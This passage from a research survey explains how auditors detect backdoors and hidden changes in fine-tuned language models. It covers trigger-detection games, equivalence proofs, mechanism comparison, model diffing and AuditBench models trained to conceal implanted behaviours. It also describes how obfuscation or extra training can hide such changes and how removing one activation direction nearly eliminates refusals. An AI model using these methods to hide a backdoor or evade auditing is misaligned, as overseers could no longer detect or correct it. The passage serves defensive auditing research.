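2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a changed function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger.
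5. The defender, who can read the function's full description and draw more examples from the distribution, has to accept the input or reject it as a trigger.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. The defender never has both functions. Someone who had f could run it on the same input and compare the answers. A developer could do this by keeping the reference model running beside the changed one, but that would roughly double the compute, and the comparison would also flag every intended difference.

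The attacker must choose f before learning the trigger x*. Without this rule, the defender could have no way to tell f from f*. For example, an attacker who already knew x* could choose an f that returns 1 only at x* and an f* that returns 1 only at some other random string, with both returning 0 everywhere else. Either way, the defender would receive a function that returns 1 on a single string, and an input on which it almost certainly returns 0.

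#### How rare the change has to be

For a defender with unlimited computing time, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. For functions that return 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, d is 1, because no threshold gives 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger.

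Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender's chance of losing is within a constant factor of d · ε, until it reaches one half, the chance of losing by guessing. The defender therefore wins almost every time only if ε is far smaller than 1/d.

An example shows why a larger ε favours the attacker. Suppose there are d equally likely inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, and f follows a pattern chosen at random. Changing f's answer only at x*, one of these inputs, affects a share 1/d of them and produces another pattern that was just as likely to have been chosen.

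If ε is small enough, the defender can win by learning from labelled examples of the function it received and predicting that function's output on the suspicious input. If there are far fewer than 1/ε examples, they probably include no input on which f and f* differ, so the prediction is effectively of f's output. If the actual output differs from the prediction, the input may be a trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh examples and takes a majority vote. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, the proof uses about 200,000 examples per round and, with enough rounds, limits the defender's chance of losing to about 1.5 per cent.

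For ReLU networks, d grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights. For a network with billions of weights, the guarantee would cover only changes that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

#### What a defender can do in reasonable time

The learning method in that proof takes exponential time, so it is too slow to be useful in practice. But some classes are efficiently learnable, meaning that an algorithm can use random examples to produce a function that is very probably almost right, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Christiano and colleagues show that every such class is also efficiently defendable for small enough ε, because the defender can use the faster algorithm instead. The reverse does not hold, although they admit that their counterexample is somewhat contrived.

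Decision trees give a more natural example of a defence that is faster than learning. A tree checks one bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all strings are equally likely, a leaf 20 levels deep receives about one string in a million. A change that affects very few strings requires a very deep leaf at the trigger, in either the original tree or the changed one. The original is unlikely to have one there, since in a tree with 1,000 leaves fewer than one random string in 1,000 gets 20 levels deep. The defender can therefore check how deep the input goes and reject it if it goes too deep.

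Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it uses the way the function computes its answer. They also show that an obvious extension, flagging any input that gives some gate in a logic formula an unusual combination of values, fails on an example found by Thomas Read. Read's formula differs from a much simpler one on a single string, yet each of its gates receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula without changing its outputs exposes a part that is active on only about one string in 2^(n−1). Whether an inspector can see the trigger therefore depends on which of two equivalent mechanisms the attacker used.

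In the worst case, the defender has no efficient method. Christiano and colleagues prove this for Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates, when the number of gates can grow polynomially with n. They assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. They also assume that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that an efficient program can scramble a circuit, without changing its outputs, so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent circuits it started from. In 2021, cryptographers showed how to build such a program from well-studied assumptions. If both assumptions hold, an attacker can change a circuit's answer on a single string, and no polynomial-time defender can detect the change noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger.

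Neural networks can compute anything such circuits can, so under these assumptions no efficient method recognises triggers in every possible network. An efficient method may still exist for the networks that ordinary training produces. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce their construction, although they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. A real defender may also know more than the one in the game, including the training data and the history of the weights. In Christiano and colleagues' construction, a defender who knew the secret key used to build the original function could easily spot the trigger.

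They are interested in the game because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to stop when those signs are missing. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, since nothing picks the trigger at random in a real model. They are also wary of learning-based defences against deceptive alignment, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model.

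### Proving that two networks agree

Formal verification doesn't depend on trying an input that contains the trigger. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, a test checks one input, while a proof covers every input in a specified region. In equivalence checking, a proof of ε-equivalence means that two networks' outputs stay within the tolerance ε of each other everywhere in the region, including on rare or well-hidden inputs. For classifiers, engineers can instead try to prove top-1 equivalence, which means that both networks always choose the same label.

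The usual method bounds each network separately, layer by layer. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, the reference network computes max(0, 2x), and the changed network computes max(0, 2.1x). The separate output bounds are 0 to 2 and 0 to 2.1, which show only that the outputs differ by at most 2.1. Differential verification tracks the difference itself. Before the ReLU, the difference is 0.1x, which is at most 0.1, and the ReLU doesn't change it because neither network's value is ever negative. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates the advantage with two copies of the same network, where tracking the difference gives exactly zero but separate bounds accumulate errors.

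In larger networks the bounds are usually loose. If they are too loose to prove equivalence, the program splits the region into smaller parts and tries again. It may also propose an input on which the networks seem to differ too much, and running both networks on that input shows whether they do.

The proof covers only the chosen region of inputs, and expanding that region to include every possible input doesn't solve the problem. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, notes that two image classifiers are very unlikely to agree on every possible input, most of which don't show anything recognizable. It suggests proving agreement for images close to those in a given set. *Revisiting Differential Verification* proposes requiring the changed network to agree only where the reference network is sufficiently confident of its answer. This allows proofs over larger regions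 but leaves out low-confidence inputs, which an attacker may prefer.

#### How large the networks can be

Proving equivalence is computationally hard. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that finding a violation of ε-equivalence between two ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. *Revisiting Differential Verification* proves the same for top-1 equivalence.

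Practical tools do better than the worst case, but only on small networks. *Revisiting Differential Verification* tested its tool on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with five hidden layers of 50 units, and compared each with a copy that had 5 to 30 per cent of its units deleted. Within two minutes per problem, the tool proved equivalence in 150 of 306 cases and found a violation in 153. On a network for reading handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 100 units, it proved equivalence in 352 of 701 cases and found a violation in 62, leaving two in five undecided. Each digit case covered only small changes to one image, or arbitrary changes to a few of its pixels.

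The largest networks in these experiments had three hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 2.9 million weights. A language model with 8 billion weights is nearly 3,000 times as large. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a related method that compares one network's outputs on two similar inputs. Its experiments still used the aircraft networks and small image classifiers.

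Both the size and the transformer architecture of language models make them hard to verify. Attention layers in transformers multiply activations by one another, which makes tight bounds harder to compute. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes transformer verification as being at a very early stage. Its experiments test whether small sentiment classifiers keep their answer when the numbers representing a few words shift slightly. They examine each classifier on its own rather than comparing two models.

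*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reaches the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but only for the task of closing quotation marks. It verifies a specially constructed component rather than the mechanism GPT-2 itself uses. The proof holds only for a declared set of inputs, and the paper reports a counterexample outside that set.

Text also lacks the convenient regions that images have. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a verifier that can only query a model needs, in the worst case, about as many queries as there are prompts. To need fewer, it has to use the model's internal structure or restrict the prompts to a set with a simple description.

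Even a finished proof may not exactly describe the network that runs. Most tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* notes that no available equivalence checker comes with a principled argument that its proofs still hold under rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested verifiers that analyse the program code itself, including rounding. Their success rate fell to single-digit percentages on whole networks.

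Developers can already prove that a software change leaves a very large model's computation the same, provided the weights stay the same. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) presents a tool that checks whether two versions of a model's program describe the same computation, for instance before and after an engineer splits the work across several processors. It handles models as large as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 within minutes, because it can match the steps of the two programs without working out what the weights do. This method can't show whether fine-tuning is inert, because fine-tuning changes only the weights and leaves the steps identical.

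## How often the same outputs come from different mechanisms

On the mechanism view, a changed mechanism is a warning even if the outputs are identical. The more often harmless training changes mechanisms, the weaker that warning is. If separately trained networks often reach the same answers in different ways, an auditor who finds a different mechanism has only weak evidence of a problem.

The studies differ in how closely they match the outputs. Some results require exactly equal probabilities on every input, and others only equal accuracy.

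### What equal outputs imply about the last layer

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models that compute probabilities in the way most language models and classifiers do. Such a model turns an input x into a list of M numbers, its final embedding f(x). For each possible output y, such as a token, it also has a list of M numbers g(y), the unembedding. To score y, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives f(x)·g(y). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

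p(y | x) = exp( f(x)·g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x)·g(y′) )

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′.

Some changes to the embeddings can't affect the outputs. If the first entry of every embedding doubles and the first entry of every unembedding halves, all the products stay the same. Rotating both sets of vectors together also preserves the products. The linear identifiability theorem, which Nielsen and colleagues take from earlier research, rules out nonlinear changes. If two models of this form give equal probabilities to every output on every input, and one of them meets a "diversity" condition, then f(x) = A·f′(x) for all inputs, where f and f′ are the two models' embeddings and A is a single invertible matrix.

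The diversity condition requires differences between the vectors to span the whole M-dimensional space. After a reference input's embedding is subtracted from the other embeddings, M of the results must be linearly independent. The same must hold for the unembeddings after a reference output's unembedding is subtracted. Without this condition, part of an embedding may have no effect. For example, if the second entry of every unembedding is zero, the second entry of the embedding f(x) can be anything. Language models can easily meet the condition because they have many more tokens than dimensions (GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens).

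In the proof, dividing p(y | x) by the probability of the reference output y₀ cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). The probabilities therefore determine this number for every y. With M independent differences g(y) − g(y₀), this gives M linear equations for the M entries of f(x), which have exactly one solution. The other model's embedding satisfies M linear equations with the same values, so each embedding is a fixed linear function of the other.

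An auditor can use this to handle the rotating representation that Bricken and colleagues worried about, at least in the last layer. A rotation is a linear map, so the auditor can fit the best linear map between the two models' final embeddings and ignore any difference that the map removes. If a difference remains, the theorem implies that the models' outputs differ on some input.

Two networks might produce the same final embedding through quite different computations in their earlier layers. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

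### When the outputs are only nearly equal

In practice, the theorem helps an auditor only if nearly equal outputs imply nearly equivalent embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence between outputs doesn't guarantee this. For any tolerance above zero, there are two models whose KL divergence is within it but whose embeddings are far from linearly related.

A small version of their construction has two-dimensional embeddings and four labels. In the first model, the unembeddings for "cat", "dog", "ship" and "truck" have length ρ and point right, up, left and down. Each picture's embedding has length 1 and points the same way as its label's unembedding. The second model swaps "dog" and "ship", along with their pictures. Both models give a cat picture a score of ρ for "cat" and 0 for "truck", but the first gives it 0 for "dog" and −ρ for "ship", while the second does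 the reverse. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other, because cats and ships are opposite each other in the first model and at right angles in the second.

The KL divergence is 0.13 nats with ρ = 3 but only about 0.0005 with ρ = 10, even though the embeddings are the same. It drops because both models give almost all the probability to the correct label when ρ = 10. KL divergence weights each disagreement by the reference model's probability, so a disagreement about which wrong label comes second hardly affects it.

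In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the unembeddings from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. After the best linear fit, the correlation between the two models' embeddings stayed at or below 0.001.

They therefore define a second measure, the log-likelihood variance distance, which doesn't weight labels by their probability. Roughly, they rescale a label's log-probabilities in the two models to a comparable spread, subtract one from the other, and measure how much the difference varies across inputs. They do the same for each input across labels, and keep the largest value. In the simulation, this distance stayed at about 1.32 throughout.

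If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two models' embeddings, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in each embedding. This guarantee is weak. For embeddings with 4,000 entries, it is useless unless ε is below 1/8,000. Even the small image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained were too far apart for it to apply.

Those classifiers show that retraining can rearrange embeddings. The researchers trained them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with two-dimensional embeddings. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one model, and between automobiles and horses in another. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1. The pair is therefore evidence that models that perform equally well can have different embeddings, not that models with nearly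 equal outputs can. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks differed less from one another in both outputs and embeddings, so the variation may shrink as models grow.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Below the last layer, researchers have to work out a network's algorithm case by case. An early example is modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, where 10 plus 3 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a "clock" with 59 hours and found two different algorithms.

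Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, 10 lies at 300 degrees and 3 at 90. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30, which is the position of 1. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which for 10 and 3 lies inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees. Every other pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to.

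Pizza can't distinguish the sums of pairs that lie opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoints are all at the centre. With 12 numbers, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still easy to confuse. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell from 100 to 32.8 per cent. With three circles, it was 91.4 per cent.

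Trained networks of both kinds answer every sum correctly, so accuracy can't distinguish the two algorithms, but logits can. In a Pizza network, the logit of the correct answer falls as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, while in a Clock network it doesn't depend on how far apart they are. A strict enough comparison of probabilities would therefore not count these networks as having the same outputs. Zhong and colleagues also measured how the logits respond to small changes in each number's embedding. The responses to the two numbers had a similarity of 99 per cent in a Pizza network and 33 per cent in a Clock network.

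The choice of algorithm depended on the network's design. Clock requires multiplication, which attention can provide, whereas Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLUs can compute. As Zhong and colleagues let networks use more of the attention mechanism, the learned algorithm changed sharply from Pizza to Clock. Most networks were harder to classify. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of the rest for later.

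### How much detail a mechanism includes

Whether Clock and Pizza count as different mechanisms depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. In both kinds of network, each cluster of neurons favours answers spaced at roughly equal steps, and the clusters together single out one answer. An auditor comparing the networks at this level would report no difference between Clock and Pizza, even though their individual operations differ greatly.

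Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test of whether two models share an algorithm that doesn't require identifying the algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't contribute to the task, so each variant should still run the same algorithm. They then compare activations, allowing for a linear map. Their score, congruity, is 0 if each model always resembles its own variant more than the other model, and 1 if this happens only half the time, which means the models can't be distinguished by this comparison.

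Sun and Toneva calibrated the congruity score on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two count to detect duplicates. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Transformers with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms are.

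Sun and Toneva also tried the method on language models. In indirect-object identification, a model has to complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found one circuit for this in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia, a family of open models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva had to know which parts belonged to the circuit to make the variants, so an auditor using their method would still have to find the circuit but wouldn't have to interpret it.

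### Circuit sizes in equally accurate networks

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide something closer to a base rate in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Each network had six hidden units, and all 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy.

To find out which units carried this information, He and colleagues copied the activations of some units from one run into another, much as Huang and colleagues did with Llama 3. The copy succeeds if the network then answers as though given the input that the activations came from. They define the circuit size as the smallest number of units that can be copied with success more than 90 per cent of the time. Ten networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had a size of three and one had a size of four. Two of these networks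 picked at random would have different circuit sizes about half the time, and even circuits of the same size might work differently.

The language models in the study varied less than the headline numbers imply. He and colleagues examined six models with GPT-2 small's architecture, all 98.9 to 99.8 per cent accurate at indirect-object identification. OpenAI's original needed three attention heads for the task. The other five, trained with the same recipe but different seeds, needed two. In four of those five, one head was in layer 8 and the other in layer 10, so the seeds may have led to much the same mechanism. Some of the apparent variety also comes from the researchers' choice of threshold. If a circuit must succeed 95 per cent of the time instead of 90, two of the five models also need three heads, because their best pairs succeed only 90.5 and 90.7 per cent of the time.

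Other mechanisms recur across models. In five instruction-tuned models that refused most harmful requests, He and colleagues cut the refusal rate from 65–91 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent by removing a single direction from the activations.

An auditor usually compares a model with its own descendant rather than with one trained separately, and there is little evidence about such pairs. He et al. followed one of the GPT-2-size models through the second half of its training. At the 95 per cent threshold, its circuit size went from two to three and back to two, while accuracy on the task stayed between 97.3 and 99.2 per cent. Ordinary training can therefore change the measured size of a circuit without much effect on accuracy.

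### How many trials a claim about a mechanism needs

In a trial, a researcher might copy some activations and observe the result, or just run the model on an input. Any claim about a mechanism has rivals, which are mechanisms for which the claim would be false. He et al. use KL divergence per trial to measure how far each rival's results would be from the actual ones. The information distance D* is the divergence of the closest rival under the best choice of experiments.

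Suppose an auditor wants a risk of at most α of asserting the claim when it is false. The average number of trials needed is then at least

ln(1/α) / D*

because each trial adds about D* nats of evidence against the closest rival, and the total has to reach ln(1/α). For α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3, so a D* of 0.01 means at least 300 trials. If D* is 0, the experiments can't separate the actual mechanism from its rivals, and no number of trials is enough.

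An auditor cannot establish a mechanism from outputs alone when a rival mechanism produces the same outputs. Researchers constructed such a pair, partly to study a theory that ties consciousness to internal organisation. A recurrent network of four units and a simple chain of units have identical input–output behaviour at a fixed delay, so tests at that delay cannot distinguish them. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

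With access to the internals, the number of trials needed depends on how close a set of units' success rate is to the claimed threshold. If the claim is that the set succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time, and it actually succeeds 92 per cent of the time, the minimum is about 1,260 trials, and the test that He and colleagues designed typically took 5,800. If the set succeeds 91 per cent of the time, the minimum is 5,230 and their test took 22,500, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of trials.

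Researchers usually estimate success rates on a batch of prompts and use those estimates to determine the circuit size. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this procedure accepted it 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000. Some reported differences between circuits may be only sampling error.

It can also be much harder to prove that a small circuit is not enough than to prove that it is. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, both name countries' capitals with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy, but the smaller model needs three heads and the larger needs only two. He et al. needed 132 trials to show that two heads are enough in the larger model, since they only had to find one pair that works. To show that no two heads are enough in the smaller model, they had to rule out all 56,280 pairs, which took about 114,000 trials.

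### Two networks that draw the same skull

Most of these comparisons match networks only by accuracy. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that match far more closely. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. Running a network on every pixel produces a picture that completely records its behaviour on those inputs, and both networks produce the same picture of a skull.

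The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. Kumar and colleagues took a second network with an equivalent architecture and random starting weights, and trained it to reproduce the original's output.

The bred network and its copy work very differently inside. In the bred network, the skull's left–right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the copy, the symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation fractured, because it splits up information that belongs together, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect one another. Viewing the activations in different coordinates didn't reveal a hidden order, so the two representations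 probably differ by more than a rotation.

The difference in mechanism also matters when someone changes the weights. Adjusting a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth wider or make it wink, and the picture still looks like a skull. In the copy, such adjustments only distort the picture.

Kumar and colleagues argue that a fractured representation makes a network worse at learning and at generalising. This remains a hypothesis, since they describe their work as a position paper in a toy domain, and adjusting weights by hand isn't the same as training. Their evidence from language models includes GPT-3, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials but failed in three trials with chickens, ducks and geese. Testers could find that failure without looking inside the model. Picbreeder works so differently from ordinary training that this pair of networks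 is a poor guide to how often fine-tuning would produce such a contrast.

### How strong a warning a bare difference is

Suppose one changed model in 1,000 has a planted trigger, and planting a trigger always changes the circuit size. If harmless changes also change the circuit size half the time, as the 30 recurrent networks would suggest, finding a different size raises the probability of a trigger only from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. If harmless changes did so only 1 per cent of the time, the probability would rise to about 9 per cent.

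When a fine-tuned model gives the same outputs as the reference model, its mechanism probably differs well under half the time, because it starts from the reference model's weights. None of these studies measures this rate. An auditor could estimate it by fine-tuning the reference model several times on harmless data and using the same comparison to check how often the mechanisms differ. The estimate would apply only to that kind of fine-tuning and that level of description.

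A different mechanism is a better reason to doubt that a change is inert when the claim covers later training or access to the weights. The skull networks respond differently to edits, and the students that Lee and colleagues trained to match the same oracle relearned Korean at different speeds. Even for these broader claims, a difference in mechanism alone doesn't show which model is more dangerous, or whether either is.

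An auditor learns more from knowing what the new mechanism is than from knowing only that it differs from the old one. For example, an auditor who knows that a network uses Pizza, and not just that it doesn't use Clock, can expect any errors to fall on pairs of nearly opposite numbers and test those pairs first.

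## What comparing the insides of two models has revealed

If a developer fine-tunes a language model on documents that give false advice about baking cakes, the model's answers on other subjects may read much as before. But its activations on those subjects may still differ from the reference model's in a way that reveals the fine-tuning was about baking. Researchers can test this by doing the fine-tuning themselves, because they then know what an auditor should find.

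### Traces of fine-tuning in unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined 33 models fine-tuned from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six had trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, which made them misaligned more broadly. Another six had learned a guessing game in which they gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The last was a student model with a preference for cats, from the subliminal learning experiments.

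The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its reference model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the reference model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all the samples, which gave one list of numbers for each position.

To read such a list, the researchers inserted it into a prompt whose pattern makes a model name the word an activation represents. For the cat-loving model, the most likely words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The researchers also steered the fine-tuned models by adding a multiple of the list to their activations while the models answered everyday requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat-loving model added cats to it.

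An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and had to work out the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. Other GPT-5 agents received only the two models' ordinary answers to the same 20 requests. Most agents could also send some prompts of their own to both models. A second language model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant getting the broad subject right and higher grades required specific details.

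| What the agent received | Prompts it could send | Models with grade 2 or higher | Models with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Activation differences on irrelevant text pointed to real differences elsewhere, and an agent given the activation differences needed far fewer prompts. The guessing-game models were an exception, since agents without the activation differences did very well on them because the game comes up openly in those models' responses.

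### Why narrow fine-tuning is easy to spot

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by biasing its predictions towards cakes, whatever the text. They tested this on three small models by taking the part of the activations that lies along the average difference and replacing it with the reference model's values. On the fine-tuning documents, the loss rose in all three, so the difference had been helping there. On ordinary text, the loss fell in two of them, so the difference had been hurting. In the third it rose slightly, about as much as when the researchers replaced unrelated directions.

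The result on ordinary text also means that the difference between those two models affected their next-token predictions as well as their internals. An auditor might have noticed it by comparing probabilities instead of reading answers. Aranguri and McGrath's amplification method uses small shifts of this kind. The experiment therefore shows that comparing activations works better than reading the models' text, but not that it works better than every possible comparison of outputs.

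The traces are also easy to weaken. Minder and colleagues added ordinary web text to the 40,000 fine-tuning documents, and even 4,000 extra texts made the traces much harder to read. With equal amounts of both, no agent reached an average grade above 2. With only 4,000 extra texts, the trace in the smallest Llama model fell to the level of an unaltered model, but the model also learned the false facts less fully. In the other two models, learning of the false facts declined considerably less. A model can therefore learn a false fact while leaving little trace of it, and someone who wanted to hide a change could do so with some extra training.

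Broad training leaves few readable traces. Training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left minimal traces or none, and training for a realistic specialist field left traces that were weaker than those of narrow training but still partly readable. Minder and colleagues also compared raw models with chat models that had later learned false facts, and the narrow stage still stood out even though the comparison covered both stages of training. They warn that narrowly trained models are unrealistic stand-ins for ordinary post-training, so the 91 per cent is probably a generous estimate of what an auditor would achieve on a commercial model.

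### What answers alone can show

Kempf and colleagues compared two ways of finding differences between models without access to the internals of the models being compared. In the first, a language model reads pairs of responses, describes how they differ and groups similar descriptions together. The second feeds the responses to a separate "reader" model and uses a dictionary of features to count which features of the reader's activations occur more often with one model's responses than with the other's. Both methods used 1,000 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, and Kempf and colleagues checked the findings on 500 others.

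Both methods identified a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The claim that this model gave harmful advice was correct every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4 per cent of the new prompts. Only the first method showed that the fine-tuned model's responses averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the reference model.

The two methods can also find differences that nobody planted. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods showed that the newer one used more tables. A direct count confirmed this previously undocumented change. Tables appeared in 0.7 per cent of the older version's responses and 13.9 per cent of the newer version's.

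They failed on a model fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. Both correctly reported side effects of the fine-tuning, which were shorter, less detailed and sometimes broken responses, but neither mentioned gender. Kempf and colleagues later found that none of the responses put the assumption into words. Few of the prompts could have brought it out, and even on those it showed rarely and inconsistently. No method that relies on reading responses could have detected it on this set of prompts. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed it, though they did not try this.

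The Alignment Forum post *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that agents that compared two models did better than agents that examined only one when the change was subtle. On a model with a secret behaviour, however, the comparing agents found differences from the base model but missed the intended one. The post attributes this to how the model was built rather than to the agents. A fine-tuned model usually differs from its reference in many ways, so a method can report real differences and still miss the one that matters.

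### Fifty-six models trained not to confess

A fairer comparison between examining internals and examining outputs needs models that hide what they have learned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattering deference to users or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The models do not admit to the behaviour when asked directly. Some learned it from documents that describe it, and others from transcripts that demonstrate it. Sheshadri and colleagues found the models trained on documents easier to audit.

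In *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, an ICML workshop paper, Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) tried two methods on these models. In the first, an auditor subtracts the reference model's weights from the changed model's to get a matrix of differences for each part of the network that changed. Singular value decomposition splits each matrix into simple pieces, ordered by size. A matrix with the rows (5, 0) and (0, 1), for instance, has pieces of sizes 5 and 1. The auditor adds only the largest piece of each matrix to the reference model, hoping that this piece carries the implanted behaviour and the smaller ones carry the later training against confessing. The resulting model would then have the behaviour and talk about it.

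*SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a longer post on the same method, gives the details. The auditor asks the new model 15 questions that invite a confession. GPT-5 reads the answers and makes ten guesses at the behaviour, and the audit succeeds if one of them is right. The success rate was 85 to 98 per cent for models trained on documents and 18 to 38 per cent for models trained on transcripts. Ordinary prompting succeeded on about 40 per cent of the transcript-trained models, so the method added nothing there.

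The gap may have more to do with how readily the models confess than with hidden mechanisms. Before they were trained not to confess, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour 59 per cent of the time and the transcript-trained ones 10.5 per cent. Even perfectly reversing that training would therefore have recovered few confessions from the transcript-trained models. The method also did worst on behaviours that depend on context, which ordinary tests are most likely to miss.

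AuditBench probably suits the method unusually well, because each model has exactly one implanted behaviour. The post also tests the method on a model that had learned to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, the automatic scorer used in its training. With only the largest piece of each matrix, GPT-5 identified none of the biases, and with the two or three largest it identified three. All the AuditBench models were fine-tuned with LoRA, so the method may not carry over to other kinds of fine-tuning. The post calls its idea about what each piece carries speculative and unverified.

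The other method, adversarial decoding, uses only outputs. Like Aranguri and McGrath's method, it amplifies the difference between two models' logits, which brings up words that the fine-tuned model has become very unlikely to produce. Naphade and colleagues report that it performed as well as the weight comparison. It also worked without the original model, using a model with a prompt about safety for comparison instead. So on these 56 models, access to the weights gave no clear advantage over access to the logits.

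The weight comparison depends on behaviour too, because somebody has to question the new model and read its answers. The toy network has only one adjustable weight, so the largest piece is the whole change from 0 to 5. The rebuilt network would be identical to the changed one and would still give the usual answers to every input below 10.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests for a suspected hidden behaviour by fine-tuning only 3 to 25 per cent of a model's weights towards it. Models that already have the behaviour then show it more readily than models that don't, and this difference separated seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B. The difference disappears if the training covers too many weights. The method works because models with similar outputs can respond differently to training, but the auditor has to suspect a particular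 behaviour first.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) trains an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe in words how fine-tuning has changed it, so researchers don't have to guess what changed. So far the method is a proof of concept for reporting hidden behaviours and summarising newly learned facts.

### How crosscoders produce false positives

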